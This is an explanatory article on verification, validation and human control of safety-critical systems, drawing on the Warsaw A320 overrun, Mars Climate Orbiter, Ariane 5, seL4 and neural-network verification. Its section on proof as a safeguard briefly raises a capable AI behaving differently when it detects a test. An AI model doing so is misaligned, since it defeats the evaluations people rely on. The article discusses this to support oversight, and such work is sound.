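# Verification, validation and human control in safety-critical automation

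## What do verification, validation and control mean?

Safety-critical automation is automatic equipment whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, driving software and radiotherapy machines. Engineers guard against harm from these systems in three ways. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, a written statement of what it must do and under which conditions. Validation is checking that a system that meets its specification does what people need in real use. Control is the ability to monitor the system while it runs and change its behaviour in time to prevent harm. Verification and validation happen mostly before a system enters service.

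The terms are easy to confuse in the abstract. One landing at Warsaw in 1993 separates them unusually well.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one of the pilots and one passenger died. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) traces the landing second by second.

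An A320 slows down on the runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Deploying either device in flight could be disastrous, so the aircraft's computers kept both locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers unlocked if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots (about 133 km/h). The reversers unlocked only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on wheel speed.

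Air traffic control had told the crew that earlier aircraft had met windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed in that case. The tower reported a light wind, mostly from ahead, but a weather front was crossing the airfield, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. It had passed a height of 50 feet at almost 159 knots, nearly 30 above the recommended speed for its weight. The pilot banked slightly to the right to balance the crosswind, and the right main gear touched first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway.

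For the next nine seconds very little slowed the aircraft. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, found they did not work and asked his colleague to help. The nose wheel came down and the crew set the reverser levers to full. The left shock absorber did not compress until 1,525 m. Two seconds later the spoilers were fully up, the wheel brakes began to work after about four seconds, and the reversers reached full power after five. By then too little runway was left to stop. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and struck the embankment 90 m further on.

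*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) reconstructs the landing numerically to explain why the sensors failed to register that the aircraft was on the runway. Leyman, a visiting professor at City University in London who declared earlier connections with Airbus, filled gaps in the published data with his own estimates. He calculated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of just under 59 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. The two shock absorbers needed 6.3 tonnes each, or 12.6 in total, so they could not both compress, and even a landing with the wings perfectly level would have brought a delay of about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition also failed, because the worn tyres were aquaplaning (sliding on a film of standing water) and the wheels never spun up.

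The first of the three questions is whether the system met its specification, and the investigation's evidence indicates that it did in this landing. The aircraft was serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers deployed when the specified conditions were met. Checking the braking logic against its requirements would not have revealed a fault.

The specification was not right for real-world conditions on the Warsaw runway. Compressed shock absorbers and spinning wheels are both sensible signs that an aircraft has landed, but an aircraft landed there without producing either.

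The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw found that a crew could not override the lock-out to operate the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. The wheel brakes had an alternate mode, but its switch also controlled the anti-skid system. The only other override was to abandon the landing and climb away, which the investigators judged justified and still feasible. But the bump of the right gear had misled the pilots into thinking that both gears had touched down, and they kept trying to brake.

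The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, and added that design features of the aircraft and thin information in the manual about landing distances had affected what the crew did, so calling this a software accident would be too simple. Leyman calculates that either of two changes, made alone, would have had a similar effect. With a different trigger, one main gear plus the nose gear, the aircraft stops 2,745 m from the start of the runway, just inside its end. With the speed at 50 feet held to the 20 knots of excess that the manual allowed, it stops at 2,700 m. (He also quotes 2,510 m for the different trigger, but in his table that figure assumes a runway without aquaplaning.) He concluded that isolating a single cause is not useful, and the choice of cause matters little for the definitions here. The Commission still made a recommendation about control, which was that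 Airbus study emergency use of the spoilers and reversers regardless of the aircraft's logic.

### Boehm's two questions

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, gave the distinction between verification and validation its usual form. *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (Boehm, 1979) applied both terms to requirements and designs, which are written before there is any program to test. His 1984 article is the usual source for two questions that engineers still quote: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

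The article also gives formal definitions, which are less helpful. In the version reproduced in UC Irvine's teaching slides, verification means determining whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation means evaluating the software at the end of development to ensure that it complies with the software requirements.

These definitions do not quite match Boehm's questions. They make verification a chain of comparisons, design against requirements and code against design, and validation a final comparison of the finished product with the requirements. If the requirements contain a mistake, the product can comply with them perfectly and still carry the mistake into service. The A320's braking logic could have passed both checks. GlobalSpec's textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* has the same difficulty. It first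 defines the two activities jointly as review, analysis and testing for compliance with requirements, acknowledges that this does not readily distinguish them, and then turns to Boehm's questions, which have deservedly lasted better than the definitions.

Current standards have shifted the focus of validation from the requirements document to the system's use. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard for systems engineering, verification requires objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation requires objective evidence that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. NASA's handbook for software engineers also includes in validation a check that the requirements contain the right behaviours for the environment in which the system will operate "under nominal and off-nominal conditions". Off-nominal conditions are those outside the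 normal range, such as a flooded runway with a tailwind above the limit.

The change also affects when validation can happen. A check on the requirements themselves can start as soon as somebody has drafted them, whereas a comparison with the requirements at the end of development comes when mistakes are expensive to fix. Before the A320 was finished, a pilot who read a draft of its conditions could have asked what happens when an aircraft lands fast, on one gear, in standing water.

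The two activities also call for different evidence. Verification has a text to compare the system with, so a disagreement about the result is in principle one that people can settle. Validation has no such text. It depends on people who know the work, on trials in realistic conditions and on records of what has gone wrong before, and it never quite finishes, because the world in which the system operates can change after approval. (How much confidence any amount of testing can justify is a statistical problem of its own.)

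### Control as a separate question

Boehm's two questions cover a system only up to delivery. Three decades later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) extended the scheme to systems in operation. The article was the basis of an open letter on artificial intelligence (AI) research, but its section on robustness would apply to any automation. It lists four ways a system can fail to perform as its makers intend and assigns each its own field of research: verification, validity (the article's word for validation), security and control.

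Security means preventing unauthorised people from intentionally manipulating a system. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document, phrases it as "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" Security overlaps with verification in practice because attackers exploit bugs, but it deals with opponents who deliberately search for weak points, whereas accidents involve no opponent. Deliberate attacks require other methods and are outside the scope here.

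Russell and colleagues define control as meaningful human control over a system after it begins to operate. It addresses the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Anyone asking this accepts that verification and validation can fail, and that an error has got through. Russell and colleagues say it "may be desirable" to retain such control over certain safety-critical systems, especially vehicles and weapons.

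*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book for general readers, defines control more concretely as the ability of a human operator to monitor the system and change its behaviour if necessary. An operator is the person who watches the running system and can intervene, such as a pilot, a driver or a control-room worker. Operators can lack either the information they need or the means to intervene. Tegmark's example of missing information is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The captain had command of the ship but no warning light or other visible sign that the doors were open, and 193 people died when it capsized. At Warsaw, the pilots noticed at once that the aircraft was not braking, although they did not know why, but they had no means of releasing the spoilers.

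Tegmark's definition leaves out time, and the Warsaw accident is a good reason to include it. The spoilers and reversers did eventually deploy, and the delay would have mattered little if the runway had been long enough. An override (an operator's action that replaces or stops what the automation is doing) is useful only if the operator can notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm happens.

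### The formal version

Russell and colleagues also give the relation between the terms a compact logical form. A theorem about a verified system reads "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", or in symbols

φ ⇒ ψ

Here φ (phi) stands for the operating assumptions, the conditions in the world under which the specification is expected to hold, and ψ (psi) stands for what the system must do. Verification establishes that if φ holds, the system will do ψ. It does not establish that φ holds or that ψ is worth having.

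The proof that a system meets its requirements if the assumptions φ hold can be very strong. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to obtain a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. They add that such results are harder to get for machines that move about in the world. The correctness of ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known model of the computer it runs on, but designers know only part of the environment in which a robot or vehicle operates, so its safety depends far more on whether φ is true.

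A verified system can then fail in two ways. First, φ may be false. The theorem still holds, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true, but it guarantees nothing. Second, φ may be true and the system may satisfy ψ, but ψ may be the wrong requirement. The standard illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

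Which of these happened at Warsaw depends on how one writes the specification. Suppose ψ is "the spoilers extend on an aircraft that has landed, and never on one that is flying". Then the braking logic needs an assumption φ, roughly "an aircraft that has landed has either both shock absorbers compressed or the wheels of both main gears turning faster than 72 knots". The logic satisfies ψ wherever φ holds, but on 14 September φ was false. Suppose instead that ψ is "the spoilers extend when both shock absorbers are compressed or the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots". This version assumes little beyond working sensors. The aircraft satisfied it, but it was not what the pilots needed.

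So the same accident can count as a false assumption or as a wrong requirement. Writing it as a false assumption is much better for safety, because a pilot or a tyre engineer can then see the assumption and object to it. The assumption can also be expressed in numbers. Leyman estimated that the logic would work at speeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 and Airbus's allowed 15, which left margins of 3 and 8 knots. He thought 8 much more reasonable and 3 not enough, in winds that might reach 30 knots. This kind of argument is validation, and it is possible only when somebody has stated the assumption.

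Validation cannot itself be a proof because, as Russell and colleagues point out, notions such as "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition against which to prove ψ. They also note a common observation in software verification that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. One way to try to avoid the problem with φ is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the information it has, which they mention as a practical approach for systems in partly known environments. This helps, but the braking computers at Warsaw would have met that standard, because holding the spoilers down was correct given the signals from the landing gear.

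The argument that a system is safe has three premises: the system meets its specification ψ if the assumptions φ hold, φ does hold, and meeting ψ gives people what they need. Verification supports the first premise, sometimes with a proof. Validation supports the other two with evidence, which never amounts to proof. Human control is for cases where one of the premises turns out to be false, including when the verification contained an error.

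Human control can itself become one of the assumptions in φ. Tegmark discusses the fatal crash of a Tesla in May 2016, when the car drove into the trailer of a truck crossing the highway. He attributes the crash to two bad assumptions: that the bright white side of the trailer was part of the sky, and that the driver was paying attention and would intervene. A designer who relies on a person to catch failures is assuming that the person will be alert, and that assumption needs validation like any other.

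### People in, on and out of the loop

Discussions of control usually classify systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action without a person's decision, as when a machine proposes a treatment and a doctor must confirm it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in before the system's action takes effect. Many writers, including Tegmark, use "in the loop" loosely for all human control, so readers may need to check what an author means by it.

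The out-of-the-loop arrangement is common. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injector pumps, which operate too fast for any person to supervise. Their designers set strict limits in advance and build the enforcement into the machine. According to Manheim and Homewood, this is enough without a person only if the designers have formalised all the relevant scenarios. That is realistic for a pump but much less so for an aircraft landing in a storm.

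Being in the loop also does not guarantee control. The pilots at Warsaw were literally in the loop, because the spoilers and reversers would extend only if the crew had selected them. But selecting them was not sufficient, and the crew had no way to meet the condition that was missing. Manheim and Homewood describe a different problem. Some systems include a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, with no real provision for that person to disagree. They call the result "a veneer of human oversight". They think a human in the loop can provide effective control, but only by intentional design and with an argument that the particular system achieves it, which seems the right burden of proof.

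### Control and oversight

"Oversight" is also a common term, and regulations tend to prefer it. Manheim and Homewood object that legal texts and standards confuse it with control, so a company can meet a requirement for human oversight even if nobody can stop the machine. They use "control" only for operational measures taken before or during operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" covers review after the fact, as well as policy and governance at any time, and is meant to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives to avoid more. The distinction comes partly from research on company boards, where one definition of control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight means supervising others' work without doing it oneself.

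The Warsaw accident involved both oversight and control. The investigation was oversight, and it led to recommendations about the braking logic and the manual, which came too late for flight 2904. In the cockpit, the captain on the right had both roles. He was testing the captain on the left, who had not flown for 90 days, which is a form of oversight. He was also in command of the aircraft, which is control. These roles can conflict, because an examiner has reason to hold back and watch the candidate when a commander may need to step in. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw found that the captain in command had allowed the other pilot too much independence, and thought the unusual make-up of the crew was the probable reason for their poor cooperation.

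The boundary between oversight and control is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. Management can treat this as an automated line with separate oversight of its products, or as a single system with a human in the loop. An alarm that summons a person when readings look abnormal counts as oversight under their scheme, but it prevents nothing unless the person can intervene. They therefore conclude that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately requires control.

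Their use of "control" is also broader than that of Russell and colleagues or Tegmark, because it includes limits that designers set before operation begins. In this sense, the lock-out on the A320's spoilers was a control. The narrower sense, the ability to monitor a running system and change its behaviour in time, is more useful for asking what a person adds. It also distinguishes the lock-out from the override the crew lacked.

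More recent schemes still treat control separately. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, divides the field into development, assessment and control. For safety-critical automation in general, verification, validation and control compare as follows.

| | Question | When people ask it | Evidence they use | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
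| **Verification** | Did I build the system right? | During development, and again after every change | Proofs, tests and reviews that compare the system with its specification | The system departs from its specification |
| **Validation** | Did I build the right system? | From the first draft of the requirements to trials in real conditions, and again when the use or the surroundings change | Realistic trials, the judgement of people who know the work, records of accidents and near misses | The operating assumptions are false, or the requirements ask for the wrong thing |
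| **Control** | I built the system wrong; can I fix it? | While the system is running | Displays, alarms and the observed behaviour of the system | A fault that verification and validation missed goes on to cause harm |

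## Which errors do verification and validation catch, and which do they miss?

Verification and validation both continue throughout a project. Following one requirement for a hypothetical insulin pump, from the first discussion of hazards to the first patients, shows where each comes in and which errors it catches.

### One requirement, from hazard to trial

The pump delivers a dose of insulin under the skin each time a patient with diabetes presses a button. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much of it can cause unconsciousness or death.

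The team begins with hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances that could lead to harm. For example, a patient could get too much insulin by pressing the button again because nothing seemed to happen. The team therefore writes a requirement: "The pump shall deliver no more than 10 units of insulin in any 60 minutes." Validation means checking whether this limit protects patients.

A programmer then writes software that keeps a running total and refuses any dose that would take it above 10. But the program resets the total at the start of every clock hour, so a patient can take 10 units at 1.55 and another 10 at 2.05, which makes 20 units in ten minutes. Verification here means comparing the code with the words "any 60 minutes", and someone can find the error this way without knowing anything about diabetes.

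The corrected pump goes into a clinical trial. One participant eats through a long evening and takes 8 units at seven, eight, nine and ten o'clock. No dose breaks the limit, but insulin keeps working for several hours, so the doses add up, and by eleven the participant's blood sugar is dangerously low. The pump has met its specification, but the specification is wrong because 60 minutes is too short a period. The trial is validation, and it reveals an error that more testing against the requirement would have missed. A diabetes nurse reading the first draft of the requirement might also have spotted the problem with little effort.

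Real projects have more layers between the requirement and the code. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides verification into three tasks that follow validation of the requirements. Engineers must show that the detailed design meets the requirements, that the finished system matches the design, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. Extras are common because a programmer who needs one function usually installs a whole library, which leaves the pump with code that no requirement calls for.

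### How engineers verify

In review, the oldest method, people other than the author read the requirements, design and code and look for inconsistencies between them. Review doesn't require a working system, but it depends on the reviewers paying attention and consulting the right document.

In requirement-based testing, testers derive each test and its expected result from a requirement. For the pump, they would test totals of exactly 10 units and slightly more than 10, and doses 59 and 61 minutes apart. If they took the expected result from the code instead, the test would repeat the programmer's mistake. Testers still choose which cases to try, and those cases may leave parts of the program unexecuted.

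Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets the required coverage according to how severe the effects of a failure could be. At the lowest level that requires coverage, testers must run every statement at least once. At the next level, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage.

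A simplified version of the A320's spoiler logic shows what the strictest level involves. Suppose the spoilers unlock if the left and right shock absorbers are both compressed, or if the wheels are spinning fast enough. Three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Left compressed | Right compressed | Wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | unlock |
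| no | yes | no | stay locked |
| yes | no | no | stay locked |
| no | yes | yes | unlock |

Each condition has a pair of rows that differ only in that condition and give different results. The row with only the right shock absorber compressed is essentially the state of the aircraft at Warsaw. A tester who ran that test would have recorded a pass, because the specification required the spoilers to stay locked. Coverage can reveal code that no requirement-based test reaches, which is a sign of a missing test or requirement, but it cannot show that necessary code was never written.

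A formal proof covers every case rather than a selection of them. Let S(t) be the insulin the pump has delivered in the 60 minutes up to time t. The pump must keep S(t) ≤ 10 at all times, and the corrected program delivers a dose d only if S(t) + d ≤ 10. At the start, S is zero. Between doses, S cannot rise, because the pump adds nothing and old doses drop out of the 60-minute period. When the pump delivers a dose, the check keeps the new total at or below 10. So S never exceeds 10, whatever buttons the patient presses and in whatever order.

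That short argument covers an unlimited number of cases, which no set of tests can do. But it holds only if the clock is right, the motor delivers the dose that the program orders, and the memory keeps its record. If changing the battery wipes the record, the patient can receive another 10 units immediately, despite the proof.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4, the operating-system core, or kernel, whose proof Russell and colleagues cite, has the same strengths and gaps at full scale. A kernel controls which programs can use the memory and the processor, so a fault in it can undo every protection built on top of it. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues presented a kernel with 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembler, which is code written in the processor's own instructions. A computer checked their proof that the C code implements an abstract specification.

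The central theorem is that seL4's C code behaves exactly as its specification requires, a property called functional correctness. This rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. For some processors, the seL4 project has extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. Other theorems about the specification show that, in a correctly configured system, one program cannot alter another's data, interfere with its resources or read its information without authorisation.

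seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. The assembler code must be correct, which on ARM processors means about 340 lines, and so must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. Devices that write to memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. The argument about virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from each other, leaves some room for human error. And the proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels, through which one program learns about another from how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work on timing, on concurrency and on a better model of the hardware that translates memory addresses.

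The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in its verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. This is the project's own count, but it is fairly credible because the project also reports the defects that did turn up. Over the same period, developers found small faults in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Outside researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. In early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested that they could not get to produce wrong code.

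The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests for every change. Some of these tests cover verified code, to check that the kernel does what the developers intended, not just what they wrote in the specification.

### How engineers validate

Engineers use hazard analysis to trace possible harm back to its causes and decide which causes the design should remove. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that it is not an exact science and that each solution can introduce a new hazard. If engineers add a fire-suppression system, for example, they must consider what happens when it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby also think that identifying the assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole process. For an insulin pump, one such assumption is that nobody also injects insulin by hand.

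Simulation lets engineers test the system in conditions that would be too dangerous or too rare to arrange. They could run the pump's program against a mathematical model of digestion and blood sugar, varying the meals and the patient's sensitivity to insulin. The model needs validation too, because the simulation would expose the fault in the 60-minute limit if the model tracked insulin over several hours, but not if it treated each dose separately.

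Field trials expose a device to conditions that nobody thought to model. In tests with real users, observers watch people like the device's future owners use it without help. They may find that an elderly patient cannot feel whether the button has clicked, which is the problem that led to the double dose. Engineers who have used the prototype for a year are unsuitable for this test because they already know how the button behaves.

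These methods give evidence, not proof, because there is no formal statement of what is "right" to check a specification against. The pump's makers could write one, such as a requirement that blood sugar stay within certain bounds, but they would then have to ask whether those bounds are correct, and for which patients.

Proof can still help with a specification by showing that two requirements contradict each other, or that a detailed specification guarantees a simpler property that is easier to judge. The security theorems for the seL4 kernel do the latter. Many people can judge whether "no program may alter another's data without authorisation" is what they want, even though few could tell from the kernel's full specification whether it is safe.

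### Two lost missions

Two space accidents show the difference in practice. Both vehicles were uncrewed and relied on critical software from experienced organisations, and both accidents have detailed official reports.

The Mars Climate Orbiter launched in December 1998 and disappeared on 23 September 1999 as it went into orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) attributes the loss to a mismatch in units. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to take momentum out of them. Each firing also changed its path slightly. Ground software calculated the size of each push and passed it to the navigators in a file. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software supplied pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated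 every push by that factor.

The errors accumulated over nine months. The navigators had planned the orbiter's first closest approach at 226 km above Mars. Estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km in the final week, and to 110 km about an hour before the engine burn. The lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive was 80 km. After the loss, corrected calculations put the actual altitude at 57 km.

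Verification is meant to catch errors like this one. The written requirement was correct, and someone could have found the mistake by comparing one output file with it. The board found that developers had not properly used the interface specification, and that nobody appeared to have tested the ground software from end to end. NASA (2009) later attributed the loss to a verification and validation process that did not confirm that the software met its requirements.

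The investigators also found that the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array. The expected rate was a false operating assumption, and the extra firings multiplied the effect of the wrong unit. The team had a chance to correct the error in flight. Within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, navigators could see that something was wrong with them, but they reported the problem by e-mail instead of through the formal system for anomalies. Just before arrival, staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but nobody had prepared for one and they did not carry it out.

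Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the break-up to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part of the software aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

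About 37 seconds after the start of ignition, the alignment program tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the format can hold. The program reported an error and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

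The programmers had considered this kind of error and identified seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor, and reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three small enough. This was true for horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the project partners had agreed not to include its trajectory in the unit's specification.

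The software reused in Ariane 5 relied on an assumption about its surroundings that no longer held, so this was mainly a failure of validation. The unit could pass a test against its specification because the specification did not include the new trajectory. The engineers also used software substitutes instead of the real units in simulations of the whole flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board considered their reasons technically valid but concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault.

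People still disagree about how to classify the Ariane 5 failure. The inquiry board blamed "specification and design errors" in the software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argues that the accident was instead a failure of system engineering. Verification might also have helped indirectly. An engineer who tried to prove that the conversion could never overflow would have needed an upper limit for the horizontal velocity. The proof would have succeeded with Ariane 4's limit but failed with Ariane 5's or with no limit. The attempt would at least have made someone check which rocket the limit came from.

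### When behaviour comes from data

For the pump, the orbiter and the rocket, people could write down what the software had to do. A driving system must recognise pedestrians, and nobody can write that requirement out in full. A pedestrian may be a child in a costume, a person in a wheelchair or a pair of legs behind a parked van. The system receives only the brightness of millions of pixels, and no formula separates the images with a pedestrian from those without.

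To build a vision system with machine learning, developers collect labelled images and adjust the numerical weights of a neural network until its answers match the labels. They hope, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, that a system that works on the training examples will work on all similar ones. This method removes much of what verification needs. Engineers can still check the program that runs the network, but they have no design that explains why a given weight has its value, and no complete requirement to compare the result with. The examples serve as part of the specification, and if they include few wheelchair users at night, reading the code will not reveal the gap.

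Some narrower properties can still be put in writing. The most common is local robustness: if the network labels an image x correctly, it must give the same label to every image x′ in which no dot differs from x by more than a small amount ε. In symbols,

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

Even a small picture has far too many such variations to test one by one, so verification tools calculate with ranges instead. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The tools carry ranges like these through every layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, the property holds for all the variations.

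Simple ranges soon become too wide because they ignore how quantities are related. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, x − x is always zero, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools track some of these relationships. When the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into smaller cases and check each one, which can take a very long time.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe what seven such tools faced. Some of the problems were:

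| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold for every state within set bounds |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice, over ranges of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
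| Estimator of an aircraft component's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays stable, or moves in the right direction, as sensor readings vary |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values vary |

These are the sizes of the networks that people entered. The tools did not necessarily prove every property of these networks, and they often ran out of time. On the main set of problems, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,493 cases and found a counterexample in 1,082.

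ACAS Xu is a better candidate for proof than its size suggests. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can write a requirement about a whole range of real encounters. The guarantees for image networks are much narrower. The vision transformers in the table misclassify about four images in ten, and proving that a label is stable does not show that it is correct. In another problem, the property covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car needs to recognise pedestrians through rain and darkness, from a camera that moves many metres every second.

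The verification tools also contain errors. Kaulen and colleagues recorded 62 wrong or unsupported answers from three of the seven tools on the main problems, and 55 of these came from a tool whose developer calls its proofs unsound. They also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. A longer-term aim is for each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

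Some researchers verify a network together with a mathematical model of the machine it steers, for example to show that a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. In 2026, a friendly competition applied four tools to 12 problems of this kind. The programme for a January 2026 session of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) presented robots guided by vision and language as a reason for the work. Networks for such tasks can have billions of parameters, and verification is still far from handling them.

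### Should proof be the main safeguard?

Some researchers, including Tegmark, want proof to be the main safeguard for advanced AI. They argue that testing is not enough because a very capable system may meet situations its testers never imagined, or behave differently when it detects a test. They see proof as the only way to get a guarantee, because a proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those an intelligent opponent would choose.

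Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine work for a computer. The advocates therefore sensibly propose that people ask a powerful AI system to write a program together with a proof that it meets their requirements. People would then have to trust only the requirements and a small checking program, not the AI system. For neural networks, the advocates also propose using AI tools to work out what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier to verify. The record of seL4 supports the first proposal. The second is still a research programme, and the results on image networks show how much work remains.

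A proof covers only what its model of the world contains. The seL4 project fully accepts this limit, and making proofs easier to produce would not remove it. For a kernel, the model has to describe a processor and some memory. To prove that a household robot will never injure anyone, engineers would need a formal definition of injury and an accurate model of people, furniture and stairs. An AI system could help write that model, but checking the proof would not show whether the model was accurate.

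Advocates can reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, which might have helped both at Warsaw and with Ariane 5. A short list of assumptions is far easier to check than thousands of lines of code, and some assumptions can be monitored while the system runs. They can also choose to prove properties that depend on few assumptions about the world. For example, a proof that a chip will not run a program without a valid authorisation code requires a model of the chip, but not a theory of what people want.

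Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more modest use of proof. They think it is infeasible to understand learned components almost completely, so they would guard them with simpler, conventionally engineered parts and give those parts the strongest assurance. In the pump, a learned program could propose doses while a few lines of verified code enforce the limit. This is the most convincing role for proof at present, but it does not suit every system. A guard on a car's braking system also has to detect the pedestrian, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge is difficult without machine learning.

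## How much can testing prove before a system is used?

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is correct can still run it for a long time and count its failures to estimate the failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, mile or use. Long tests find many faults, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a new aircraft or car needs to know how rare the remaining failures are. No affordable test can show that for the most serious failures.

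### The bound for a test without failures

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour, and what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

If a system fails on average once in 1,000 hours, it has a 37% chance of surviving a test of 1,000 hours and a 5% chance of surviving one of 3,000 hours. A clean test of 3,000 hours is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. To make this general, choose a level of confidence C, such as 95%, and find the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 1 − C:

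e^(−λt) = 1 − C

λ = −ln(1 − C) / t

After t hours without a failure, a tester can claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below −ln(1 − C)/t. This bound is about 3/t at 95% confidence and 4.6/t at 99%.

Here, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95% probability that the system is good enough.

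The table applies the formula to targets like those that *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) discusses for IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems.

| Claim about the system | Failure-free evidence at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
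| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
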